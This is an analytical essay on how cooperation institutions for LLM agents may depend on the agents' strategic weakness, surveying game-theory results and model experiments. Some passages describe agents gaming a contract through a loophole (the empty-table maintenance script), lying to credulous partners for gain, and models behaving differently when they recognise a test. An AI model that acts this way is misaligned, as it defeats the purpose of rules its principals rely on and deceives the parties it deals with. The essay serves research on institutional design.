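# Institutions that work only because current AI agents are weak strategists

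## What it means for an institution to depend on weak players

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, makes the decisions. The model reads a description of the situation, picks an action, reads the result and picks again. Developers are building such agents for commerce, financial trading and negotiation, where they deal with agents that work for somebody else. Whoever runs the platform where the agents interact has to set its rules. Researchers have begun to test possible rules on current agents and report which ones produce cooperation, but some of those rules may work only because the agents are poor strategists.

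Suppose two firms share a database for ten weeks, and each has an agent that decides every week whether to do its half of the upkeep. The host adds a rule that each agent can see what the other did in earlier weeks and may respond in kind. In a trial, both agents do their half in all ten weeks, and the host credits the rule. Then one firm installs a stronger model. Its new agent skips the work in week ten, because no later week remains in which the other agent could retaliate. The other firm upgrades too, and its agent expects this and also skips week ten. Since both agents will skip week ten whatever happens in week nine, neither has a reason to do its half in week nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. The unchanged rule had worked in the trial because neither agent considered what would happen in the final week.

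Economists use "institution" to mean a set of rules that fixes what agents can do, what they learn and what they receive. Papers on AI agents often say "mechanism" instead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the wider term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact.

### The game and its solutions

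Each week of upkeep is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares institutions on six language models. The first number in each pair is agent A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
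|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2. A player's best response is the strategy that earns it the most, given what the others do. In this game the best response is always to defect, which earns 3 points rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so mutual defection is an equilibrium and mutual cooperation is not. Two agents that reason well about their own points therefore end with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models also defect when they meet only once.

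Games with several moves can have equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. For example, the dilemma could have a second stage in which each agent may give up 1 point to remove 2 from the other. If both agents plan to cooperate and to punish a defector, a defector would end with 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of 2, so the two plans are best responses to each other and cooperation is an equilibrium. But after a defection the victim holds 0 points, and punishing would bring it to −1 with no later benefit, because the game is then over. An agent that cares only about points would not punish. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats because it must remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including those that play never reaches. In a game with a known end, one can look for it by backward induction, solving the game from its last move to its first, as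 the stronger agents did with the ten weeks. The threat of punishment therefore deters only an opponent that doesn't work out that the victim would lose by carrying it out.

### Five kinds of institution

With repetition, the same agents meet again, so each can respond to how the other treated it before. Emanuel Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of a supplier that serves a buyer reliably to keep a valuable relationship. With reputation, an agent meets new partners each round, but they can see its record, as buyers in an online marketplace can see a seller's ratings. In both cases, experimenters often leave the number of rounds open and fix a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another will follow.

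Sanctions let players, or an authority over them, take something from a defector, though whoever imposes the penalty often loses something too. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* focuses on sanctions because they give an institution's rules consequences.

A mediator is a third party that follows a published plan to act for players who delegate their choice to it. Suppose it cooperates if both agents delegate and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Two delegating agents then get 2 points each, and an agent that delegates never earns less than it would by defecting itself. A contract is an enforced agreement that sets payments between players based on what they do. If a contract makes each defector pay the other agent 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 point instead of 3, and cooperation becomes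 the best response whatever the other agent does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, then repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts each have a subgame perfect equilibrium that delivers the payoffs of that outcome. Repetition and reputation need a high enough continuation probability, and reputation also needs records that extend to the partners of past partners. The theorem establishes only that cooperation is possible. Defection by everybody in every round remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four institutions, and Tewolde cautions that a language model may not find a cooperative equilibrium or play it correctly, even when one exists.

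### Three explanations for one record

The host of the database had a log of ten weeks in which both agents cooperated and earned 20 points each. Three quite different facts about the agents could explain it.

Cooperation may have been in each agent's interest. Self-interest cannot fully explain it when ten rounds are announced, because defecting always earns more in the tenth. But suppose the host had left the end open, with the continuation probability of 0.8 that Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, and the game had happened to last ten rounds. An agent would then expect five rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, steady cooperation earns an expected 5 × 2 = 10 points. Defecting from the start earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four further expected rounds, for a total of 7, so the agent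 that calculates best cooperates.

Or the agents may have been disposed to cooperate, meaning that they tend to do so, for example because of training, even when they can see a more profitable option. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, similarly separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. An agent trained to be helpful might do the upkeep in week ten even though it knows it would gain more by shirking. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes an environment in which passing on information raises the other agents' payoffs and leaves the sender's own unchanged, so an agent that withholds it cannot be doing so for gain.

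The remaining possibility is that the agents are weak strategists who would have taken the extra point in week ten if they had noticed it.

All three kinds of agent leave the same log. The log also doesn't show how much an agent could have gained by defecting, because nobody defected and so the partner never had to respond. If the partner would have defected in return, the most an agent could have gained was 1 point, by defecting in week ten for a total of 21. If the partner would have cooperated regardless, an agent could have defected every week and collected 30. Exploitability is the most a player could gain by switching to its best response to the others' behaviour. Here it is either 1 or 10, depending on how the partner would have responded to defection.

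The same doubt applies to published results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, citing 100-round games that Fontana and colleagues ran with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. According to Tewolde and colleagues' summary of that work, these earlier models forgave more and retaliated less than humans do. Training models to be agreeable would produce this behaviour, but so would their failure to work out when retaliation would benefit them.

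Economists disagree about whether people cooperate in public-goods games by choice or because they misunderstand the incentives. In these games each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everybody, and people pay in more than they would if they were only trying to maximise their own earnings. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* attributes most of this to confusion. Contributions declined most when players could see their own payoffs, most players showed confusion about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers, and most admitted that they wanted to make as much money as possible. Wang and colleagues, responding to earlier work that also blamed confusion, made players pass a quiz on the incentives first and reported that only 2.5 to 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. *Confusion remains an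 important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) replied that in one of Wang and colleagues' two experiments, 74 per cent of players passed the quiz and still got the earlier work's comprehension question wrong. Since researchers disagree about whether people understood a game even after an explanation and a quiz, a log of a language model's cooperative moves is weak evidence of why it cooperated.

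The three explanations for cooperation imply different outcomes as strategic ability rises. Strategic ability is how well an agent finds strategies that serve its goal, including ones the designer did not foresee. If incentives sustain cooperation, better strategists should cooperate at least as reliably as worse ones, because they find the cooperative equilibrium more often and make fewer mistakes in playing it. However, universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium able agents will settle on. If disposition sustains cooperation, the outcome cannot be predicted from ability alone, because it depends on whether the stronger model's training preserved the tendency to cooperate. If weakness sustains cooperation, it should fall as ability rises, and the fall may be abrupt because one agent's discovery of a new strategy changes the best responses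 of all the others.

A real upgrade changes a model's ability and training together, so it is hard to tell which one changed its behavior. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) reports that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation in a public-goods game where traditional models do better. The reasoning models may have found that they could gain by contributing less, which the others missed, or their training may have weakened a habit of contributing. Only experiments that vary either ability or training while holding the other constant can distinguish these explanations.

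### Weakness-dependent institutions

A weakness-dependent institution gives good results with weak strategists and bad ones once agents find their best responses. Trials with weak agents alone therefore can't show that an institution is free of this defect. An institution that depends on its agents' dispositions has a different weakness, because it fails when someone brings in an agent with different training, even if that agent is no cleverer. Trials with weak agents can also make a sound institution look poor. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts are too complicated for some less capable models to reason about. If so, a sound institution that uses contracts could give poor results until more capable agents take part.

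The dependence takes three forms. In one, the database rule holds only as long as no agent uses backward induction, reasoning from week ten back to the present.

Credulity is acting on a message or signal without asking whether the sender had reason to make it true. (Here, to "believe" a message means only to act on it.) Suppose the host lets the agents announce each week what they are about to do. The announcements are cheap talk, which means they don't directly change the sender's payoffs, don't bind anyone and can't be checked. Two agents that act on each other's promises will cooperate, and the host may conclude that communication works. But an agent that has worked out that its promise doesn't change its own payoffs will promise to cooperate, then defect and take 3 points.

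Some institutions work only because no agent searches for loopholes, which are actions that comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Suppose the host replaces the promises with the contract described above and defines upkeep as running the maintenance script once a week, so that a program can enforce it. An agent can then run the script on an empty table and owe nothing under the contract, while the other agent does the real work. The two-by-two payoff matrix in which cooperation was the best response doesn't include this action.

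As models get stronger, they may lose some of these weaknesses before others. Reasoning back from week ten takes a short chain of arithmetic over moves that the rules list, while finding the empty table requires thinking of a move that nobody listed. An institution that still works after one model upgrade may therefore fail after the next.

### Tilli's case against toy experiments

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a Cooperative AI Foundation blog post of 26 November 2025, Cecilia Elena Tilli, the foundation's associate director for research and grants, warned against reading too much into such trials. In her view, current language-model agents are not very strategic or goal-oriented, so what an experimenter scores as cooperation or defection may not reflect any strategic intention. Cooperation that results from "strategic incompetence" could then lead to "false reassurance" if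 people take it as evidence of safe behaviour more broadly.

She has other reasons for doubting experiments with small games. Results from simple games are easy to classify but hard to carry over to complex settings, and in more complex games it is difficult to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning skill. Agents also react strongly to framing that doesn't affect the payoffs. The classic games probably occur in the training data too, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may explain why their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. Finally, models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and a stylised dilemma looks very different from the work that agents do in deployment.

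Tilli bases the claim that agents are weak strategists on a 2024 study by Hua and colleagues, which is now dated. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested pick the dominant move in a single game and mostly justify their choices by their own payoff. Her warning still holds, because an agent that finds the better of two moves in a printed table may still fail to notice that a round is the last, that a promise is empty or that a definition has a gap. The more competent the agent looks in the simple game, the more readily an observer will trust its cooperation in the harder one.

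Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents one at a time instead of treating whole scenarios as evaluations. Some researchers would test how a given property changes the outcome when agents interact. She cites the finding by Piatti and colleagues that agents manage a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do. Others would measure how far an agent has the property, as Oesterheld and colleagues do with a set of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning. Her candidate properties include altruism, the discounting of future rewards, deception, the ability to identify equilibria, and exploitability. Researchers could test a single property across many unrelated tasks, which reduces the effect of any one framing, and could track how it changes as general capability grows. Some of these tasks would also be harder for agents to recognise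 as tests.

Within norm compliance, she suggests separating agents that comply to avoid the consequences of a breach from agents that comply without weighing those consequences, which matches the distinction between incentive and disposition. She expects the tendencies of present models, which come mainly from fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour, to be a poor guide to agents trained for other purposes.

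Tilli acknowledges that if the list omits an important property or defines one badly, earlier results may lose their value. She would therefore still use simulated dilemmas to test predictions. Researchers would first predict what agents with known properties will do, then check whether they do it. A property may also appear in one group of agents and not in another, so a later workshop version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation now says in *The Science of Agent Networks* that it would like to fund research on how individual properties shape outcomes.

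Tilli considers only agents, though she grants that external infrastructure also matters. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* instead argues that researchers should evaluate the model inside its institution, since agents that are each well aligned can still produce harmful results together. Understanding how an institution depends on weak players requires both kinds of study. How far ahead an agent plans is a property of the agent, but whether planning ahead makes defection advantageous depends on the rules. The same planning that undermines cooperation in the ten-week arrangement supports it when there is no fixed end. Tewolde wrote in September 2026 that work was still ongoing on whether cooperation under these institutions survives stronger or more strategically optimised agents.

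## Cooperation that lasts because players do not reason back from the last round

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, each agent gains by defecting just before the other does. The size of the gain depends on the payoffs. Each agent gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### How ten rounds unravel

Suppose agent B plans to cooperate until round t and defect from then on, or sooner if A defects first. If A also waits until round t, it earns 2 points in round t − 1 and 1 point in round t. If A defects from round t − 1, it earns 3 points and then 1, for a total of 4 rather than 3. All other rounds pay the same either way. Defecting from round t − 2 would make B retaliate a round earlier, and A would lose the point it had gained. A's best response is therefore to start defecting exactly one round before B plans to.

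| B first defects in | A's best response | A's total over ten rounds | A's total if it doesn't move ahead of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no round | defect in round 10 | 21 | 20 |
| round 10 | defect from round 9 | 20 | 19 |
| round 9 | defect from round 8 | 19 | 18 |
| round 2 | defect from round 1 | 12 | 11 |
| round 1 | defect from round 1 | 10 | 10 |

B can make the same calculation. If A will defect from round 9, B does best to defect from round 8, and so on until both defect from the start and earn 10 points each instead of 20.

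The result does not depend on these particular plans, because no equilibrium of the ten-round game contains any cooperation. If one did, there would be a last round in which either agent might cooperate. An agent that cooperated in that round could gain a point by defecting instead. The other agent could respond only by defecting, which it was already going to do in every later round. The plan to cooperate was therefore not a best response, so it could not be part of an equilibrium. The same is true of a game with a thousand announced rounds, though the chain of reasoning is longer.

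### Why an uncertain end is different

Now let another round follow each round with continuation probability δ, and let both agents cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever. An agent that defects gains 1 point at once, because it earns 3 instead of 2. In every later round it loses 1 point, because it earns 1 instead of 2. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore a best response when

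δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat behind this equilibrium is credible because once both agents expect permanent defection, each agent's best response is to defect. The equilibrium is therefore subgame perfect.

At the threshold continuation probability of 1/2, the game lasts only two rounds on average. Able agents can thus sustain cooperation in a short game if they never know that a round is the last, but not in a game they know will last a thousand rounds. Tewolde and colleagues use a continuation probability of 0.8, well above the threshold.

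### Doubts about the partner, and limits on memory

Cooperation unravels fully only if each agent can reason back from the last round, expects its partner to do the same, and expects the partner to expect this of it, through as many steps as there are rounds. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that a small doubt can prevent this. In their model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. The number of rounds in which either player defects then has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long game the players cooperate most of the time.

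In a simplified case, the partner is a conditional cooperator with probability p and otherwise defects in every round. The agent can defect from the start, or it can cooperate in the first round, continue if the partner does the same, and defect in the last of k rounds. Compared with defecting from the start, cooperating first loses 1 point if the partner always defects and gains k − 1 points if the partner is a conditional cooperator. It is the better choice when p(k − 1) > 1 − p, or p > 1/k. In a ten-round game, a chance of just over one in ten is enough. A partner that cares only about its own points then has a reason to imitate a conditional cooperator, because doing so keeps the agent cooperating.

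Early cooperation between able agents therefore does not prove that they have failed to reason back from the last round. This cooperation still ends in defection, and it depends on agents suspecting that a partner may be a committed cooperator. They would have less reason to suspect this on a platform where every agent runs the same well-understood strategic model.

Abraham Neyman (1985) showed instead that limited memory can sustain cooperation. He modelled players as machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because it must count the rounds. A nine-state machine playing against a conditional cooperator can delay its first defection only until round 9. If it does, it earns 8 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 20 points, no more than it would earn by cooperating in all ten rounds. This protection is of little use with language-model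 agents whose prompts state the current round and the total, because those agents don't have to count.

### People learn to stop earlier

People rarely reason back to round 1 when they first play, but they move in that direction with practice. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had subjects play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against changing partners. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a game and then defected. Over the later games, they planned to defect earlier and earlier.

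*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combines a new experiment with a reanalysis of older ones. Players came to use plans like those in the table above, cooperating up to a chosen round as long as their partner did too. As they gained experience, the first defection came in earlier rounds under every set of payoffs examined. This change was slow, so in a short trial these players would still have been cooperating for most of the game.

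People also respond to whether they know when the game will end. An experiment by Pedro Dal Bó (2005) compared games of announced length with games of the same average length that ended at random. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reproduces its figures as a benchmark for language models. People cooperated in 10.1 per cent of their choices when they knew there would be two rounds, and in 27.4 per cent when each round had a 1/2 chance of being followed by another. With an average of four rounds, the rates were 21.4 and 37.6 per cent. In single-round games, where the two conditions are equivalent, both rates were close to 10 per cent. With that experiment's payoffs, the threat of permanent defection deters a selfish player only if the continuation probability is at least about 0.54, so people cooperated fairly often at 1/2 even though the threat was slightly too weak. The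 six models that Zheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they adapted less than people to changes in the game.

### What language models do in the last round

The smallest models show no sign of reasoning about the end. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models at six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round public-goods game. Each of the four players received 20 tokens a round. Every token in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player lost 0.6 tokens for each one it contributed. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in a human comparison group, but the average contribution rose slightly at every model size.

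Teo then marked the final round explicitly. The 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at every sampling temperature except one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Yet the instruction-tuned version of that model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a continuation probability than when it gave a fixed length. Teo concludes that the model has learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation but does not work through the rounds of the game it is playing.

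The title refers to level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, and so on. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, if level 0 cooperates throughout, a level-1 player defects in round 10 and a level-2 player in round 9. The Qwen models did not reason even one step back from the end of the game. But they belong to a single family from 2024, so they are a poor guide to how current models would play.

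In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between all pairings of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, including each model against itself. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, four of the five still cooperated throughout, while GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of every game and then defected.

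As Pal and colleagues point out, the four models passed up the chance to defect in the last round, which earns more points whatever the partner does. The prompt described how points would accumulate but didn't tell the agents to maximise them. In a separate experiment with no announced end, the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" led Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini to defect almost always. Cooperation under the neutral prompt may therefore depend as much on how a model interprets its task as on any inability to see the gain from defecting.

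The same study varied the chance that the game would stop after each round from 1 to 50 per cent. Claude kept the same strategy throughout, even though a partner could have earned more by defecting against it. Llama also kept the same strategy, which was to defect for ever after any defection. That strategy is a best response to itself across the whole range, so a partner could not have earned more by defecting. Gemini cooperated less as the chance of stopping rose.

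### Frontier models and the endgame

The largest comparison comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prompts stated the number of rounds. Pooled over the ten-round cooperation games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, three patterns appeared:

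| Model | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round 1, then declining | 56.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% in every round | below 2.7% |

For comparison, Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round of such games at 10 to 20 per cent.

Cooperation has moved in opposite directions at different developers. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini, with GPT-5 Nano at 1.5. But the larger, newer GPT-5.4 cooperated at 48.4 per cent. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning capability did. Since developers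 train their models differently, this is evidence that disposition explains much of the difference.

In Google's figures, Gemini 3 models cooperate far more overall than their predecessors, but Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate drops to zero as soon as its partner can no longer retaliate. A host who looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss the sharper response to the end of the game.

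### Last-round defection is only one step

Gemini 3 Pro's zero in round 10 does not show whether cooperation would unravel further. Affonso tested the nine frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one game for each combination. Tit-for-tat defects only after its opponent has defected, so even an ideal strategist playing against it would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. To find out whether a model would also defect in round 9, an experimenter would need to give it a partner that might defect in round 10.

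Affonso likens Gemini's behaviour to reputation-building in the model of Kreps and colleagues, where a player cooperates to encourage a belief about its type. But Gemini's opponents followed fixed strategies and had no such beliefs. The same moves are also the best response to a partner that retaliates, so we can explain them without assuming that Gemini tried to influence anyone's expectations.

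GPT-5's games against itself in the experiment by Pal and colleagues come closer to showing this kind of cooperation. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points per round, and a lone defector got 5. Since both sides defected in round 10 anyway, either could have gained 2 points by defecting in round 9, but neither did. GPT-5 may not have expected its partner to defect in round 10, since the prompt described the partner only as another agent. A model that learned to expect this would have a reason to defect in round 9, and its partner would then have a reason to defect in round 8.

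Claude's continued cooperation is harder to interpret. Claude mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning in the final round, which would fit a disposition to cooperate for its own sake. But Affonso acknowledges that the experiment cannot rule out that the models are simply not inclined to apply backward induction when they decide whether to cooperate. The decline from nearly 100 to 56.9 per cent is also ambiguous. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. Since some of the fixed opponents always defect, much of the decline may be retaliation rather than a response to the approaching end.

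An agent that always defects may have reasoned all the way back to round 1, or it may be looking only at the current round. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against tit-for-tat in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while one that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, so against a retaliating opponent it missed more than half of the available points. Its low cooperation rate is better evidence of short-sightedness than of strategic ability.

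### A benchmark that did not apply

Evidence about the endgame also depends on what the agents knew and on whether the recorded moves were theirs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier paper on both points. That paper reported a repeated prisoner's dilemma with seven models, in which the agents exchanged messages before each round. It compared the high rate of cooperation with the backward-induction solution, in which every player always defects, as if the players had known the maximum number of rounds.

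Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed agents only the number of the current round and did not tell them when the game would end. An agent in that position may reasonably expect the game to continue, and conditional cooperation can then be an equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the comparison because what had looked like a failure to reason back from round 15 could also have come from good reasoning about a game with no visible last round.

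The other error made Kimi K2 Thinking seem to time its defections strategically. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and the model often used them all on hidden reasoning before answering. The software recorded an empty answer as a defection, which happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 recorded moves. With these accidental defections, the model did very well against six cooperative opponents. In the original data, cooperation across all models appeared to decline to 76 per cent over the game, but among valid answers it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round 15.

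If an experimenter's software records a missing answer as defection, the error affects models that reason at length the most. Comparing them with simpler models can then wrongly suggest that better reasoners cooperate less. Results that seem to confirm the theory of unravelling may come from models that never answered.

### Gossip with an announced end

A fixed last round matters for cooperation based on reputation as well as for cooperation between repeat partners. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a donation game in which a donor can give up an amount c to give another agent a larger benefit b. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient cannot repay the donor. In the version with gossip, the recipient publishes a comment on the donor's choice that all future partners can read.

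If the number of rounds is known, universal defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, even when everybody can see every action. The last donor has nothing to gain from a good reputation and defects, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the game has no fixed end, cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents value a point in the next round at c/b of a point now or more. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cooperator gives up 1 point and the partner gains 2, so c/b gives the same threshold of 1/2.

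Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with prompts telling each agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the games with an announced end, agents hardly ever cooperated without gossip. With gossip, the reasoning models still mostly defected, but some chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, cooperated at high rates. Gossip made those chat models more cooperative, as a designer would hope, although in theory it could not affect agents that pursue their own payoff and reason back from the last round.

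This is close to a direct observation of an institution that depends on its agents being weak strategists, since replacing the chat models with reasoning models would remove most of the cooperation without any change to the rules. Benevolence is also a less likely explanation here than in Affonso's games, because the prompt told the agents to care only about their own payoff. It is still possible, since a model trained to be helpful may not follow such an instruction fully.

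When the prompt described the game as endless, the same reasoning models behaved quite differently:

| Reasoning model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

In the endless game, theory predicts defection without gossip and permits cooperation with it. The models' refusal to cooperate in the finite game therefore can't have been a general reluctance to cooperate. Among the chat models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 36 per cent of the time in the endless game even without gossip, when nobody else could learn of its generosity or repay it. Each figure averages only five runs, and results for Kimi and Qwen varied a lot between runs. Still, comparing the finite and endless games helps show whether an agent defects because it looks ahead or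 because it fails to, which a finite game alone cannot do.

### Whether agents would learn to unravel

The human experiments suggest that a single match is too short a test, since people began defecting earlier only over many matches. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, designed a comparable test for language models. In each episode, every pair in a society of five agents plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the experimenters record the round in which each agent first defects. If that round comes earlier from one episode to the next, the agents are learning to unravel cooperation as people do.

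Some of the societies include agents whose prompts tell them to remain cooperative and resist retaliating. Earlier work with people found that such resilient cooperators can slow the collapse of cooperation, and the design tests whether they do the same among language models. It can also distinguish a society that remains cooperative because no agent has reasoned back from the last round from one in which committed cooperators keep the others from defecting.

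However, the agents have less information than human players would. From earlier episodes they see only anonymous totals of cooperative and uncooperative moves, which don't show when the defections occurred. A person who has played several matches remembers that partners tended to defect near the end. If the models' first defections stayed in the same round across episodes, this missing information could be the reason. The models are also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, so stable cooperation among them would be weak evidence about stronger agents.

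Across their tests, Jung and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, while reasoning models gave up cooperation for immediate gains. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models cooperate more with partners that reciprocated. Those models had been defecting because they gave too little weight to later rounds, not because they were reasoning back from the last one.

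## Promises, messages and signals that agents believe without checking

If agents meet only once, or know which meeting is their last, the threat of later retaliation can't make them cooperate. Letting them talk before they act is a simple alternative. In some games, nonbinding messages with no direct effect on payoffs change what even able strategists do, while in others they influence only credulous agents. Cooperation can rise by the same amount in both cases.

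### When a free message carries information

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used a stag hunt, a coordination game in which four players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anybody hunts a hare, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. The game has an equilibrium where everybody hunts the stag and another where everybody hunts hares. A player expects more points from the stag if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that all three others will hunt it too. If it treats their choices as independent, it has to be about 67 per cent sure of each one.

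A message can supply that confidence. If a player announces "stag" and expects the others to believe it, its best choice is to hunt the stag, so the promise is self-enforcing. A player that secretly intends to hunt a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them after the stag, and they have no reason to suspect a lie. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this reasoning fails in games where a player who takes the safe option earns more when its partner takes the risky one. That player will promise to take the risk whatever it plans to do, so its partner learns nothing from the promise.

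The problem is worse in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used so far, the listener's cooperation is worth 2 points to the sender whether the sender cooperates (2 points instead of 0) or defects (3 instead of 1). If promises had any influence, every sender would promise to cooperate, so a strategic listener ignores them. Even a listener that believed the promise would do better to defect, because a promise, unlike an enforced contract, can't change the payoffs. A promise therefore produces cooperation only if the listener both believes it and is disposed to reciprocate.

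Many real messages fall between these extremes because the sender's interests partly match the listener's. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this case in 1982. In the standard example, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the adviser wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. If the listener believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them. But the adviser can credibly report a range.

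*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser can report only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the listener then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. If the number is exactly 0.26, the adviser wants an action of 0.38, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the reports. It prefers the lower action when the number is below 0.26 and the higher action when the number is above it, so it reports truthfully. With a bias of 0.01, the adviser can credibly distinguish seven ranges, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it can convey nothing.

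### Why a few credulous listeners are enough

Suppose 10 of the 100 agents on a platform cooperate with anyone who promises to cooperate, and defect against everyone else. The other 90 always defect. A newcomer plays a single prisoner's dilemma with one of the 100, chosen at random.

| The newcomer's plan | Against a credulous agent | Against a strategic agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| promise to cooperate, then defect | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
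| announce defection, then defect | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| promise to cooperate, then cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Lying earns 2 points more than honest defection when the listener is credulous and the same when it isn't, so lying is the better strategy if even one agent on the platform is credulous.

Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) explains why armies use feints, such as the Allies' pretence before the Normandy landings that they would attack at Calais. In standard theory a defender ignores such signals, so sending them is pointless. Crawford assumed instead that some players follow fixed habits, such as telling the truth or believing what they hear, while others are sophisticated and know that such players exist. When players with fixed habits are common enough, sophisticated senders lie and exploit the credulous, though they don't fool sophisticated listeners. When sophisticated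 players are common, their unpredictable play can protect everybody from exploitation. Credulity on a platform for AI agents may therefore do the most harm while only a few users have upgraded to sophisticated agents.

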